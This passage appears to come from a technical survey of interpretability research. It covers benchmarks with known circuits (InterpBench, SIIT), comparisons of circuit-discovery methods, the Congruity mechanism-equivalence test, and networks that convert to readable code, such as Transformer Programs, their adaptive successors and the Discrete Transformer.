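In these networks, a component is a whole attention head or feed-forward layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four heads per layer, more than most compiled models have, so some heads should not be part of the circuit. They trained each of the 16 main networks until it passed all tests of the first two kinds on held-out inputs.

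InterpBench, the resulting benchmark, contains 86 networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used only the 16 main networks to compare methods.

The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Many of the later tasks apply a function to each number separately, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, which doesn't require attention heads. Even among the 16 main networks, half of the circuits seem to have just one component, judging by the single effect size that Gupta and colleagues report for each.

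### Realism and the limits of the answer key

The semi-synthetic networks resemble ordinary trained ones more closely than compiled models do. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues compared the networks' weight distributions using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 between the compiled and ordinary networks but only 0.16 between the semi-synthetic and ordinary ones. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and recorded each network's accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies was 0.80 for semi-synthetic and ordinary networks and 0.57 for compiled and ordinary ones. ACDC usually found the circuits more easily in the compiled models.

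In a basic test of the networks' circuits, swapping a single component outside the circuit changed the answer in at most 9 per cent of cases, and almost never on most tasks. Some components outside the circuit had much larger effects in networks trained with ordinary IIT.

The known circuit is a less reliable answer key when several components change at once. Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of all components outside the circuit with their averages. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. On the two tasks with numerical answers, where an error of 0.05 counted as wrong, it was 53 per cent for bracket balance and zero for `frac_prevs`. Some of the replaced outputs must have varied, because replacing constant outputs with their averages would have changed nothing.

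Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many replacements push the network outside its normal range, as can also happen in ordinary models. Another possible cause is that SIIT swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so two of them could learn to back each other up, like the heads in the "or" example. For the 69 networks added later, training swaps randomly selected unassigned components together to discourage this.

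### Which methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC reruns the network for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all replacements at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's value by the slope of the loss at the original value. The estimate is wrongly close to zero when the loss is flat near the original value but rises further away. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the original value and its replacement (ten in these experiments). The other two methods were subnetwork probing, which was applied to whole components, and a version that works on individual edges.

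The table compares each method with ACDC. The second column gives the probability that ACDC's AUC on one randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's AUC on another randomly chosen task. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
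| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two best methods, ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients, are statistically indistinguishable and that edge-based probing is a close third. Component-based probing is fourth, and plain EAP is last. The top three are better described as tied, because the difference between ACDC and edge-based probing is very small and would not be significant after correcting for the study's ten pairwise comparisons. ACDC's lead over component-based probing is much clearer, whereas Conmy and colleagues had found mixed results for these two methods.

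Plain EAP may have come last because of how SIIT trains the networks. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. Conmy and colleagues mention later work in which gradient estimates for edges were very effective. That result also weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method which fails on their simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models.

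*MIB* (2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, includes an IOI network trained with SIIT. The network has six layers with four heads each and took 70 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. Because its circuit is known, researchers can measure what share of the edges a method reports are correct and what share of the true edges it finds.

### What semi-synthetic networks leave untested

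Making the weights more natural addresses only part of the objection to compiled models. Each InterpBench network performs one small task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. The InterpBench networks also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use the benchmark to test sparse autoencoders. They propose training networks that each contain several circuits.

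The programmer also still chooses the mechanism, and ordinary training might have produced a different one, as it did when Weiss and colleagues' networks learned bucket sort. A tool's score on InterpBench therefore shows whether it can find a given circuit in fairly natural weights, but not whether it can find the kinds of circuits that ordinary training produces.

Finally, the answer key covers only whole heads and feed-forward layers. SIIT doesn't determine whether a head's queries, keys or values carry a piece of information, or how the network encodes it. Researchers therefore can't use the benchmark to check a claim such as "this network stores positions as single numbers", which was the difference between the compressed sorting network and the original.

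*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench with a description of what each circuit component does, obtained by tracing the component back to the RASP variable it implements. Researchers can then give a language model agent the circuit and compare its explanation of each component with the program. The variety of tasks also reduces the risk that the agent recalls a well-known circuit from the literature instead of analyzing the one it was given.

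### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

Researchers can also use semi-synthetic networks to test methods that compare mechanisms without describing them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks solve a task in the same way. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

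Their method, Congruity, creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, and repeats the comparison with the roles reversed. If the two networks use different mechanisms, each should be closer to its own variant. If they share one, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. After n rounds, with s results in favour of the network's own variant, the score is

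congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is closer in all 200, 0.43 if it is closer in 157, and 1 if it is closer in 100.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. Using Gupta and colleagues' technique, they trained 100 networks for each program, all with at least 96 per cent accuracy. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method can therefore detect that two programs differ in detail but share a general approach, which the networks' almost identical accuracy would not reveal.

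Sun and Toneva then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. Earlier studies had found that models in the same family use the same circuit, but the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But some pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

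The method works without an interpretation, but it needs a circuit to identify which components it can safely change. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits, so any errors in those circuits could affect the scores.

The result also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Congruity measures how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's and back. A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a number, but not the number back into one-hot form. Congruity could therefore be low between the compressed sorting network and the original, even though both may count the smaller tokens and move each token to its place. The low score would be an error only if the encoding is not part of the interpretation. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence is meaningful only once researchers have chosen the interpretation's level of detail.

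## Transformer Programs: training a network that converts to code

In a compiled or semi-synthetic network, a programmer chooses the algorithm before the network exists. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead lets training choose the algorithm, but restricts the network so that whatever it learns can be converted into code. In the resulting model, called a Transformer Program, every step before the final output is a choice from a finite list. For example, training chooses which variable a head reads. After training, a script converts these choices into a Python program that gives the same output as the network.

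### Variables, gates and the predicate matrix

As in Tracr, each variable has its own slot in the residual stream and is stored in one-hot form. The input supplies two variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each head writes its output into a new slot and leaves the existing variables unchanged. If every variable has k possible values, a network with L layers and H heads per layer needs (2 + L × H) × k dimensions. For example, a network with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 needs 40 dimensions.

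An ordinary head can mix information from the whole residual stream, but a head in a Transformer Program has three gates, which select one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value. Each gate is a list with one entry per available variable, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the available variables are `tokens` and `positions`, the gate (0, 1) selects `positions`.

The head also has a predicate matrix, a k × k table of 0s and 1s that determines which query values match which key values. Each row stands for a query value and contains exactly one 1, so every query value matches a single key value. The attention scores are

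S = (x W_Q) W_predicate (x W_K)ᵀ

where x stacks the vectors of all positions, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that the gates define. S[i][j] is 1 if position j holds the key value that matches the query at position i, and 0 otherwise.

Tracr's direct attention matrix serves the same purpose but can have any number of 1s in each row. Allowing only one 1 per row makes the code shorter, but a single head then can't express "smaller than", which the RASP program for sorting uses. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed several 1s per row. The networks performed about as well, but their programs were harder to understand.

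Each of these heads copies a value from exactly one position. If several positions match, the head reads from the closest, and if none match, it reads from the BOS token. To pick the closest match, Friedman and colleagues multiply each score by a factor that falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N at a distance of N, where N is the length of the input. A position's own factor is also 1/N, which makes a position less likely to read from itself.

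### Counting, lookup tables and words

Copying heads can't count, so Friedman and colleagues added numerical heads. Every position starts with a numerical variable, `ones`, that always equals 1. A numerical head adds up the values at all matching positions, so if it reads `ones`, it returns the number of matches, like RASP's `selector_width`. A standard transformer needs both a head and a feed-forward layer to count matches. Numerical heads in later layers can add up earlier counts. The results are always whole numbers with a known maximum, which is N for a count and N² for a sum of counts.

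A feed-forward layer reads two variables, again selected by gates, and returns one new categorical variable. It is an ordinary small neural network, but it has so few possible inputs that the conversion script can list them all in a lookup table. For example, two categorical variables with eight values each give a table with 64 entries.

For language tasks, one-hot encoding would need one dimension per word in the vocabulary. The network instead learns to represent each word with several categorical variables, and training determines which words share a value of each variable. Four variables with 32 values each give about a million combinations, more than enough for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

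The last step is continuous. A linear classifier with real-valued weights adds up the contributions of all the variables and selects the output with the highest total, so the Python program comes with a table of weights. In slides for a conference talk, Friedman and colleagues describe this design as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier.

### Training with a falling temperature

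Gradient descent can't train a gate directly, because it changes weights in small steps and a gate can only switch between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Trying every combination of gates and predicate matrices isn't feasible either, since even the two-head network with k = 10 has about 2 × 10²² of them. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each gate and each row of a predicate matrix a probability distribution over its options, and train these distributions so that networks drawn from them make fewer errors.

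The draws use a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed for training networks with discrete variables. For options with probabilities π₁ to π_k, it computes the weights

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

where each g_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is the temperature. The noise has a useful property: the option with the largest sum log π_i + g_i is option i with probability exactly π_i. Picking the largest sum would be a jump, so the softmax replaces it with weights that change smoothly as the probabilities change.

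Suppose a gate gives `tokens` a probability of 0.6 and `positions` 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for `tokens` and 0.9 for `positions`. Adding the noise to the natural log of each probability gives −0.31 and −0.02, so this draw favours `positions`.

| Temperature | Weight on `tokens` | Weight on `positions` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | almost exactly 1 |

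At a temperature of 3, the head reads a nearly even blend of the two variables. At 0.01, it reads almost only one. Jang and colleagues explain that low temperatures bring the draws close to real discrete choices but make the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next, while high temperatures have the opposite effect. They therefore start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. Friedman and colleagues lower it from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, by the same factor at every step, so it is about 0.17 at the halfway point. They relax hard attention in the same way.

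At the end of training, they set every gate and every row of the predicate matrices to its most probable option and switch to hard attention. The Python program matches this final network exactly, but it may not match the blended network used during training. When Lee, Oozeer and Quirke converted one network partway through training (*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, 2026), it lost most of its accuracy.

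The conversion script turns each head into a function that lists which key value each query value matches. It merges query values that match the same key value, removes branches that can never run, and replaces internal numbers with readable names where it can. It also converts feed-forward layers into lookup tables.

### An induction head in code

Friedman and colleagues first tried the method on a small in-context learning task. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network must return the number that followed that letter earlier in the input, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The network had a causal mask, two layers with one copying head each, and no feed-forward layers. They trained five networks from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which made no errors on the test inputs.

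Shortened and with clearer names, its program is:

```
def match_position(query, key):
    if query == 2: return key == 1
    if query == 3: return key == 2
    ...

def match_letter(query, key):
    if query == "a": return key == "a"
    if query == "b": return key == "b"
    ...

sel_1    = select_closest(positions, positions, match_position)
previous = aggregate(sel_1, tokens)
sel_2    = select_closest(previous, tokens, match_letter)
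found    = aggregate(sel_2, tokens)
```

The head in layer 1 copies the previous token into each position. The head in layer 2 searches for an earlier position whose `previous` variable holds the current letter, and copies the token from that position.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | BOS | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
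| `found` | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | 2 | BOS | 1 |

At position 7, the query is "a". Only position 2 has "a" as its previous token, so the head returns the 1 stored there. When a letter appears for the first time, no position matches and the head returns BOS, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

This is the induction head that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary transformers, but here a reader can check every case in the code. For example, the rule for position 9 copies the BOS token instead of the token at position 8. This exception doesn't harm the search, because the inputs are ten tokens long. Position 9 holds the last letter, so no later position needs its `previous` variable.

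The result shows that training can produce an induction head under these constraints. It is weak evidence that training tends to produce one when other solutions are available, because a network with two heads has few other ways to solve the task.

### Results on the RASP tasks

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on small versions of seven tasks from the original RASP paper. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the bracket languages and 8 for the other tasks, compared with 100 in Weiss and colleagues' experiments. For each task, they generated 20,000 different inputs and used 16,000 of them for training. They tried several network sizes with five random starting points each, used separate validation data to choose the best network, and then tested it. Half of the heads in each network could copy and half could count.

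The table gives the percentage of output tokens that were correct. It also gives the accuracy in a second experiment that used no numerical variables, and the length of the main experiment's programs before and after automatic pruning.

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Accuracy | Accuracy without counting | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3, 8 | 99.79 | 99.75 | 1,893 | 713 |
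| Histogram | 1, 4 | 100.0 | 83.20 | 324 | 160 |
| Double-histogram | 3, 4 | 98.40 | 55.89 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 3, 8 | 99.83 | 99.99 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Most-freq | 3, 8 | 75.69 | 64.13 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 3, 8 | 99.30 | 99.43 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 4 | 99.09 | 99.17 | 5,406 | 733 |

Five of the seven programs exceed 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is measured per token, so the share of inputs with a completely correct answer can be much lower.

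The learned programs are also much larger than the hand-written ones. RASP's program for reverse has three lines and needs two layers with one head each. The learned version has 713 lines even after pruning, and uses three layers with eight heads each. Removing the numerical variables makes little difference on the bracket languages, although the natural way to check brackets is to count them. The trained programs evidently use other methods that work on inputs this short.

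In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues repeated five of the tasks as a student project at TU Delft. Their scores were similar to the originals on reverse, histogram and sort, higher on most-freq (82.07), and much lower on double-histogram (64.11). The low score may depend on where training started, since Friedman and colleagues had kept the best of five networks.

### How the sorting program works

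Friedman and colleagues read the code of a smaller sorting network, with two layers and four heads per layer, to see what procedure training had found. The network was more than 99 per cent accurate, and its program had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. They found a collection of heuristics, many specific to certain positions.

One head in layer 1 uses the position as its query and the token as its key. At positions 1 and 2 it looks for a 1 anywhere in the input, and at positions 3 to 6 it looks for a 4. Whatever it finds becomes more likely as the output at that position. This makes sense as a rough guess, because small numbers belong near the start of a sorted list and large ones near the end. For the input "3 0 4 1 4 2", the head votes as follows:

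| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This head's vote | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The head is right at three of the six positions. At the other three, the rest of the program has to outweigh its contribution. Friedman and colleagues also used an ordinary Python debugger to find a pair of heads in successive layers that carries a token from an early position to later ones, and a token from a late position to earlier ones.

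This head doesn't compare two numbers, and its rules would be useless for a list with a different range of values. Position-specific rules also limit a program to the lengths it was trained on, since a program trained on eight positions has no rule for a ninth. Such rules are common in the learned programs. Across the seven tasks, 79 per cent of the copying heads in the first layer used the position as their query, and 83 per cent used it as their key.

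Other programs combine sensible steps with shortcuts. In the one for Dyck-2, a head copies the previous bracket, a lookup table labels the pairs "(}" and "{)" as errors, and a head in the next layer passes the label on to later positions. The errors it labels are real, but it misses a mismatch such as "(()}", where a complete pair separates the two brackets. In the program for double-histogram, a head counts how often the current token occurs, and a lookup table reduces the count to "once" or "more than once". If the result is "more than once", the classifier favours low outputs, because several tokens are unlikely to repeat equally often in a sequence of eight.

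Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive. For harder tasks, they suggest reading a program as separate features that each make sense, rather than as one algorithm. The code includes everything the network computes because the conversion is exact, but a reader who wants to know why the sorting program works still has to add up many small contributions to its output.

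### Results on language

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to find the names of people, organizations, places and other entities in news articles. They used sentences of at most 32 words from a standard dataset, CoNLL-2003, and replaced all but the 10,000 most common words with an "unknown" token. The baseline gives each word the label it had most often in the training data. In the table, precision is the share of reported names that are correct, recall is the share of actual names that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

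| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The Transformer Program's lead over the standard transformer comes almost entirely from higher recall. Friedman and colleagues cautiously describe the two as on par. Both models were small and started from the same pretrained word vectors. The program's gain over the baseline shows that it uses context.

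To distinguish places from organizations, one head in the code copies one of the four word variables from the previous word. If the copied value belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In", the label for a place becomes more likely. The groups have no names, so a reader must infer their meaning from the words in them. This is easy for a group that contains "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but harder for one that mixes "Bank", "York" and "Commission" with the markers for the start and end of a sentence.

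On four text classification tasks, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Task | Word-based baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The baseline ignores word order, yet it beats the standard transformer on the film review and subjectivity tasks and comes within half a point of the Transformer Program. Those two tasks are therefore weak tests of what the programs can compute. Classifying questions by topic is a better test, and there the Transformer Program scores nearly 11 points above the baseline but 3 points below the standard transformer.

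### Why larger tasks fail

When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary of the RASP tasks to 16, accuracy fell for standard transformers and fell much further for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, Transformer Programs trailed by more than 50 percentage points. Standard transformers were better on most tasks but did not lead on the two histogram tasks, perhaps because a Transformer Program has counting built in.

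Sochirca and colleagues saw a similar decline, although they kept the network sizes from the small tasks and didn't search for better ones:

| Vocabulary, maximum length | Reverse | Histogram | Double-histogram | Sort | Most-freq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 99.74 | 99.95 | 64.11 | 99.98 | 82.07 |
| 8, 16 | 62.84 | 99.92 | 81.74 | 99.12 | 74.75 |
| 16, 16 | 42.06 | 99.93 | 71.30 | 88.09 | 53.76 |

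More training data helped only partly. In the hardest setting, accuracy on the reverse task peaked at 55 per cent with 50,000 examples and fell to 51 per cent with 100,000.

Either the restricted network can't express a correct program for these tasks, or training fails to find one. Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is training, and they tested this on the reverse task with length and vocabulary size 16. A correct program follows RASP's two-layer solution, except that the first head finds the length by copying the position of the end-of-sequence token. A feed-forward layer then computes which position to read from, and the second head reads the token there.

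They set the network's starting values by hand to match this program, except for the feed-forward layer's internal weights and the classifier, which always started with random values. They then repeated the experiment with one more component left random, and trained each version three times.

| Component left random | Accuracy in three runs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| variables the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
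| predicate matrix of the first head | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| variables the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| predicate matrix of the second head | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| all of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

The network can therefore represent an almost perfect solution, and training can complete one that is mostly in place but doesn't find one from a random start. Friedman and colleagues conclude that attention is harder to learn than the feed-forward layer and may get stuck in local minima. They also write that leaving even a single attention component random makes training fail, but their results contradict this. With a random predicate matrix in the first head, the three runs did nearly as well as when no further component was left random. The serious failures occur when training has to find which variables a head reads, or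 how the second head matches them.

These choices depend on one another, which may explain the difficulty. Reading the feed-forward layer's output doesn't help the second head until that output contains the right position, and the feed-forward layer gets no useful signal until the second head reads it. Weiss and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation, since their networks learned the RASP solutions when the training loss rewarded the right attention patterns.

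The evidence that optimization causes the low scores is strongest for reverse, the only task in this experiment. Friedman and colleagues say they can write perfect Transformer Programs for many of the RASP tasks, but most-freq, their worst result, may be an exception. Lee and colleagues' correct program for it uses a lookup table with roughly N^V entries, where N is the input length and V the number of symbols. With N = 8 and V = 6, that is about 262,000 entries, far more than a table with two inputs can hold. A smaller program may exist, but until someone finds one, limited expressive power remains a possible cause of the low score.

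Friedman and colleagues also accept that their modules may be less expressive than those of a standard transformer. They could add other modules, such as the `select_best` instruction proposed for RASP, but each query value would then need a ranking of all the key values instead of a single match. This would make the programs longer and harder to read.

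## Successors to Transformer Programs and tests of their correctness

Transformer Programs did poorly on the hardest tasks, and their code often ran to hundreds of lines. Later researchers have tried to solve both problems by changing the constraints on the network. Others have tested the programs more strictly and found errors even in some with perfect scores on their test sets.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

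*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes three parts of Friedman and colleagues' method. The first is how training moves from blended choices to discrete ones. Softmax never gives an option a weight of exactly zero, but sparsemax can, because it divides the scores by the temperature and then takes the closest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For the earlier gate that chooses between `tokens` and `positions`, softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, while sparsemax gives 0 and 1. Training starts with softmax and shifts gradually to sparsemax as the temperature falls.

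The second change relaxes the rule that a key either matches a query or doesn't. The new heads mix this rule with a graded score for every key:

A = g · A_rule + (1 − g) · A_score

A small network sets g, between 0 and 1, by measuring how far the rule's attention pattern is from a reference pattern. A large difference counts as uncertainty and shifts weight to the graded scores. The third change adds position encodings to the values that numerical heads sum, so these values no longer have to be whole numbers.

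The table compares the new method with Lai-Dang and colleagues' own run of the original one. Accuracy is the percentage of correct output tokens.

| Task | Original: accuracy | Original: lines | Adaptive: accuracy | Adaptive: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.74 | 859 | 99.99 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94 | 199 | 99.95 | 189 |
| Double-histogram | 66.78 | 586 | 91.81 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 945 | 99.86 | 895 |
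| Most-freq | 76.44 | 1,334 | 80.80 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69 | 1,297 | 99.93 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98 | 1,316 | 98.14 | 1,065 |

The gains in accuracy are less certain than they look. Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40 per cent on double-histogram with the original method and more training data, so the baseline of 66.78 per cent is weak. On most-freq, Sochirca and colleagues' reproduction of the original method scored 82.07 per cent, more than the adaptive version. When Lee and colleagues added the three changes to their own networks for most-freq, average accuracy over five runs fell from 81.78 to 64.98 per cent. Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation, however, which may differ from the original in important ways.

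The reduction in length is more consistent. It is greatest for classifying questions by type, where the program shrinks from 5,520 lines to 827 and accuracy changes only from 84.2 to 83.6 per cent. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat the number of lines, which they define as active branches and calls, as a measure of interpretability. But a shorter rule isn't always easier to understand. In the double-histogram programs, one head chooses where to read as follows:

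| Query position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: reads from | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptive: reads from | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The adaptive rule needs four branches instead of seven because more positions share a target. A reader can't tell from either rule why position 3 should read from position 5 or 7 to compare how often tokens occur. These excerpts also contain no graded scores or gate, so they don't show whether the code still reproduces the network exactly, as Friedman and colleagues' code does.

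### The Discrete Transformer

Categories and whole-number counts are better suited to tokens than to physical quantities. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) therefore designed the Discrete Transformer, a network whose residual stream is a list of separate real numbers. Each component selects its inputs from the list with gates like those in Transformer Programs and appends its output as a new number.

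An attention head takes one number as its query and one as its key. As in Tracr, single numbers work poorly as queries and keys, so the network turns each into a vector by interpolating between learned vectors placed along the number line. The head adds a learned bonus to each attention score based on the distance between the two positions, then copies a number from the position with the highest score. The feed-forward layer consists of small independent networks, each normally taking two numbers and returning one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list.

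Zhang and colleagues then fit code to the trained network in three steps:

1. They test two hypotheses about each attention head: that it reads from a fixed number of positions back, or that it reads the largest or smallest value in a window.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small feed-forward network and search for a formula that fits them. This search is known as symbolic regression.
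3. They work backwards from the answer, replacing each variable with its rule or formula and dropping variables with very small weights.

For the parity of the last two bits, the extracted program is, in shortened form:

```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit
V2 = previous bit
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

| Current bit | Previous bit | V3 | Output | Rounded |
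|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

The constants look arbitrary, and two heads fetch the same bit, but algebra software reduces the program to x + y − 2xy, an exact formula for the parity of the two bits x and y. A reader can easily check this formula, but it comes from a program fitted to the network, not converted directly from its weights.

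### Comparison with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 29 tasks. Of these, 24 have whole-number answers and come mainly from the benchmark for MIPS, a system that Michaud and colleagues built in 2024 to extract programs from recurrent networks. MIPS first converts a network's hidden states into integers, so Zhang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for the other five tasks, which have real-valued answers and include free fall and a damped oscillator.

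On the 24 shared tasks, the Discrete Transformer's programs were fully accurate on 20 and MIPS on 21. Neither was fully accurate on dividing binary numbers by 3, checking brackets or simulating magnetic dynamics, where the Discrete Transformer's programs scored 67, 98 and 2 per cent respectively. They also scored 99 per cent on binary addition, which MIPS solved. On the five real-valued tasks, the root mean squared error was below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues took the MIPS results from the earlier paper without rerunning the system, and left out MIPS benchmark tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes.

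The programs also solved running parity, a task that is hard for transformers, because the network writes one answer at a time and takes its earlier answers as input. Each step only has to combine the previous answer with the next bit, much as in the parity scratchpad. The code for such tasks depends on the input length. Every input had ten numbers, followed by the answers, so the program for running totals adds the latest answer to the number nine positions back. For inputs of 20 numbers, it would need the number 19 positions back.

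A further experiment shows that one dataset can lead to different correct programs. For the motion of a spring, the network normally learns

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

where x is the input and y the answer. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent answers, it learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

which follows from the first formula by substituting for y_{t−1}. They also removed the feed-forward networks from the task of finding the larger of two numbers. The network had been computing the maximum with ReLUs, and now an attention head selected the larger number directly. Researchers can thus steer the method towards a preferred form, but the program they extract partly reflects the architecture they chose.

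The method has been shown only on small networks. Each head copies one number and each feed-forward network combines only a few, so a task that uses many positions may need more layers as the input grows. Larger networks also produced redundant code: with four layers, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines, though a penalty on the output weights reduced it to 22.

### Scoring whole answers

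Lee and colleagues scored Transformer Programs on whole answers as well as single tokens. They also asked separately whether the architecture can express a correct program, whether training finds one, and whether anyone can verify it over a stated set of inputs.

Lee and colleagues used the seven RASP tasks and two addition tasks from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. One addition task labels the digits with letters as hints. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained 48 network sizes from five random starting points, for a total of 2,160 networks. They then changed the training data or the network for some tasks and checked selected results for errors. The table gives the best networks' accuracy in per cent.

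| Task | Tokens | Whole answers | Whole answers after changes | Errors found after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | none in 335,922 inputs |
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | none in 19,530 inputs |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | yes |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | yes |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | yes |
| Double-histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | none with up to seven values |
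| Most-freq | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | yes |

The first addition network got three quarters of its tokens right but fewer than one in 30 of its answers. The improvement on most-freq is hard to interpret because the score of 57.60 was measured before the network's choices became discrete, and the new test set contained more ties.

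To find errors, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a trained network and a task's definition into logical constraints. A solver then searches for an input on which the network's answer violates the definition. They accepted a counterexample only if the extracted Python program also answered it wrongly. On double-histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of six values and hadn't finished inputs of seven after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of seven values and found no errors.

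Running every input doesn't require readable code, since the same test works on an ordinary transformer. It also doesn't show whether the program is correct on longer inputs. The code becomes useful when someone needs to find the cause of an error that a check has revealed.

### A count with no label

The first histogram program answered every sampled test input correctly, but the solver found that it failed on seven copies of "4", an input within the lengths and symbols used for training. The correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program returned 6.

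The relevant part of the code, in shortened form, is:

```
def match(query, key):
    if query == "4": return key == "4"
    ...

same  = select(tokens, tokens, match)
count = aggregate_sum(same, ones)
```

At each of the seven positions, `match` selects all seven "4"s and `aggregate_sum` adds seven 1s, so `count` is correctly 7. But the classifier's table has columns only for the labels 1 to 6, and it outputs 6 because that label has the highest score.

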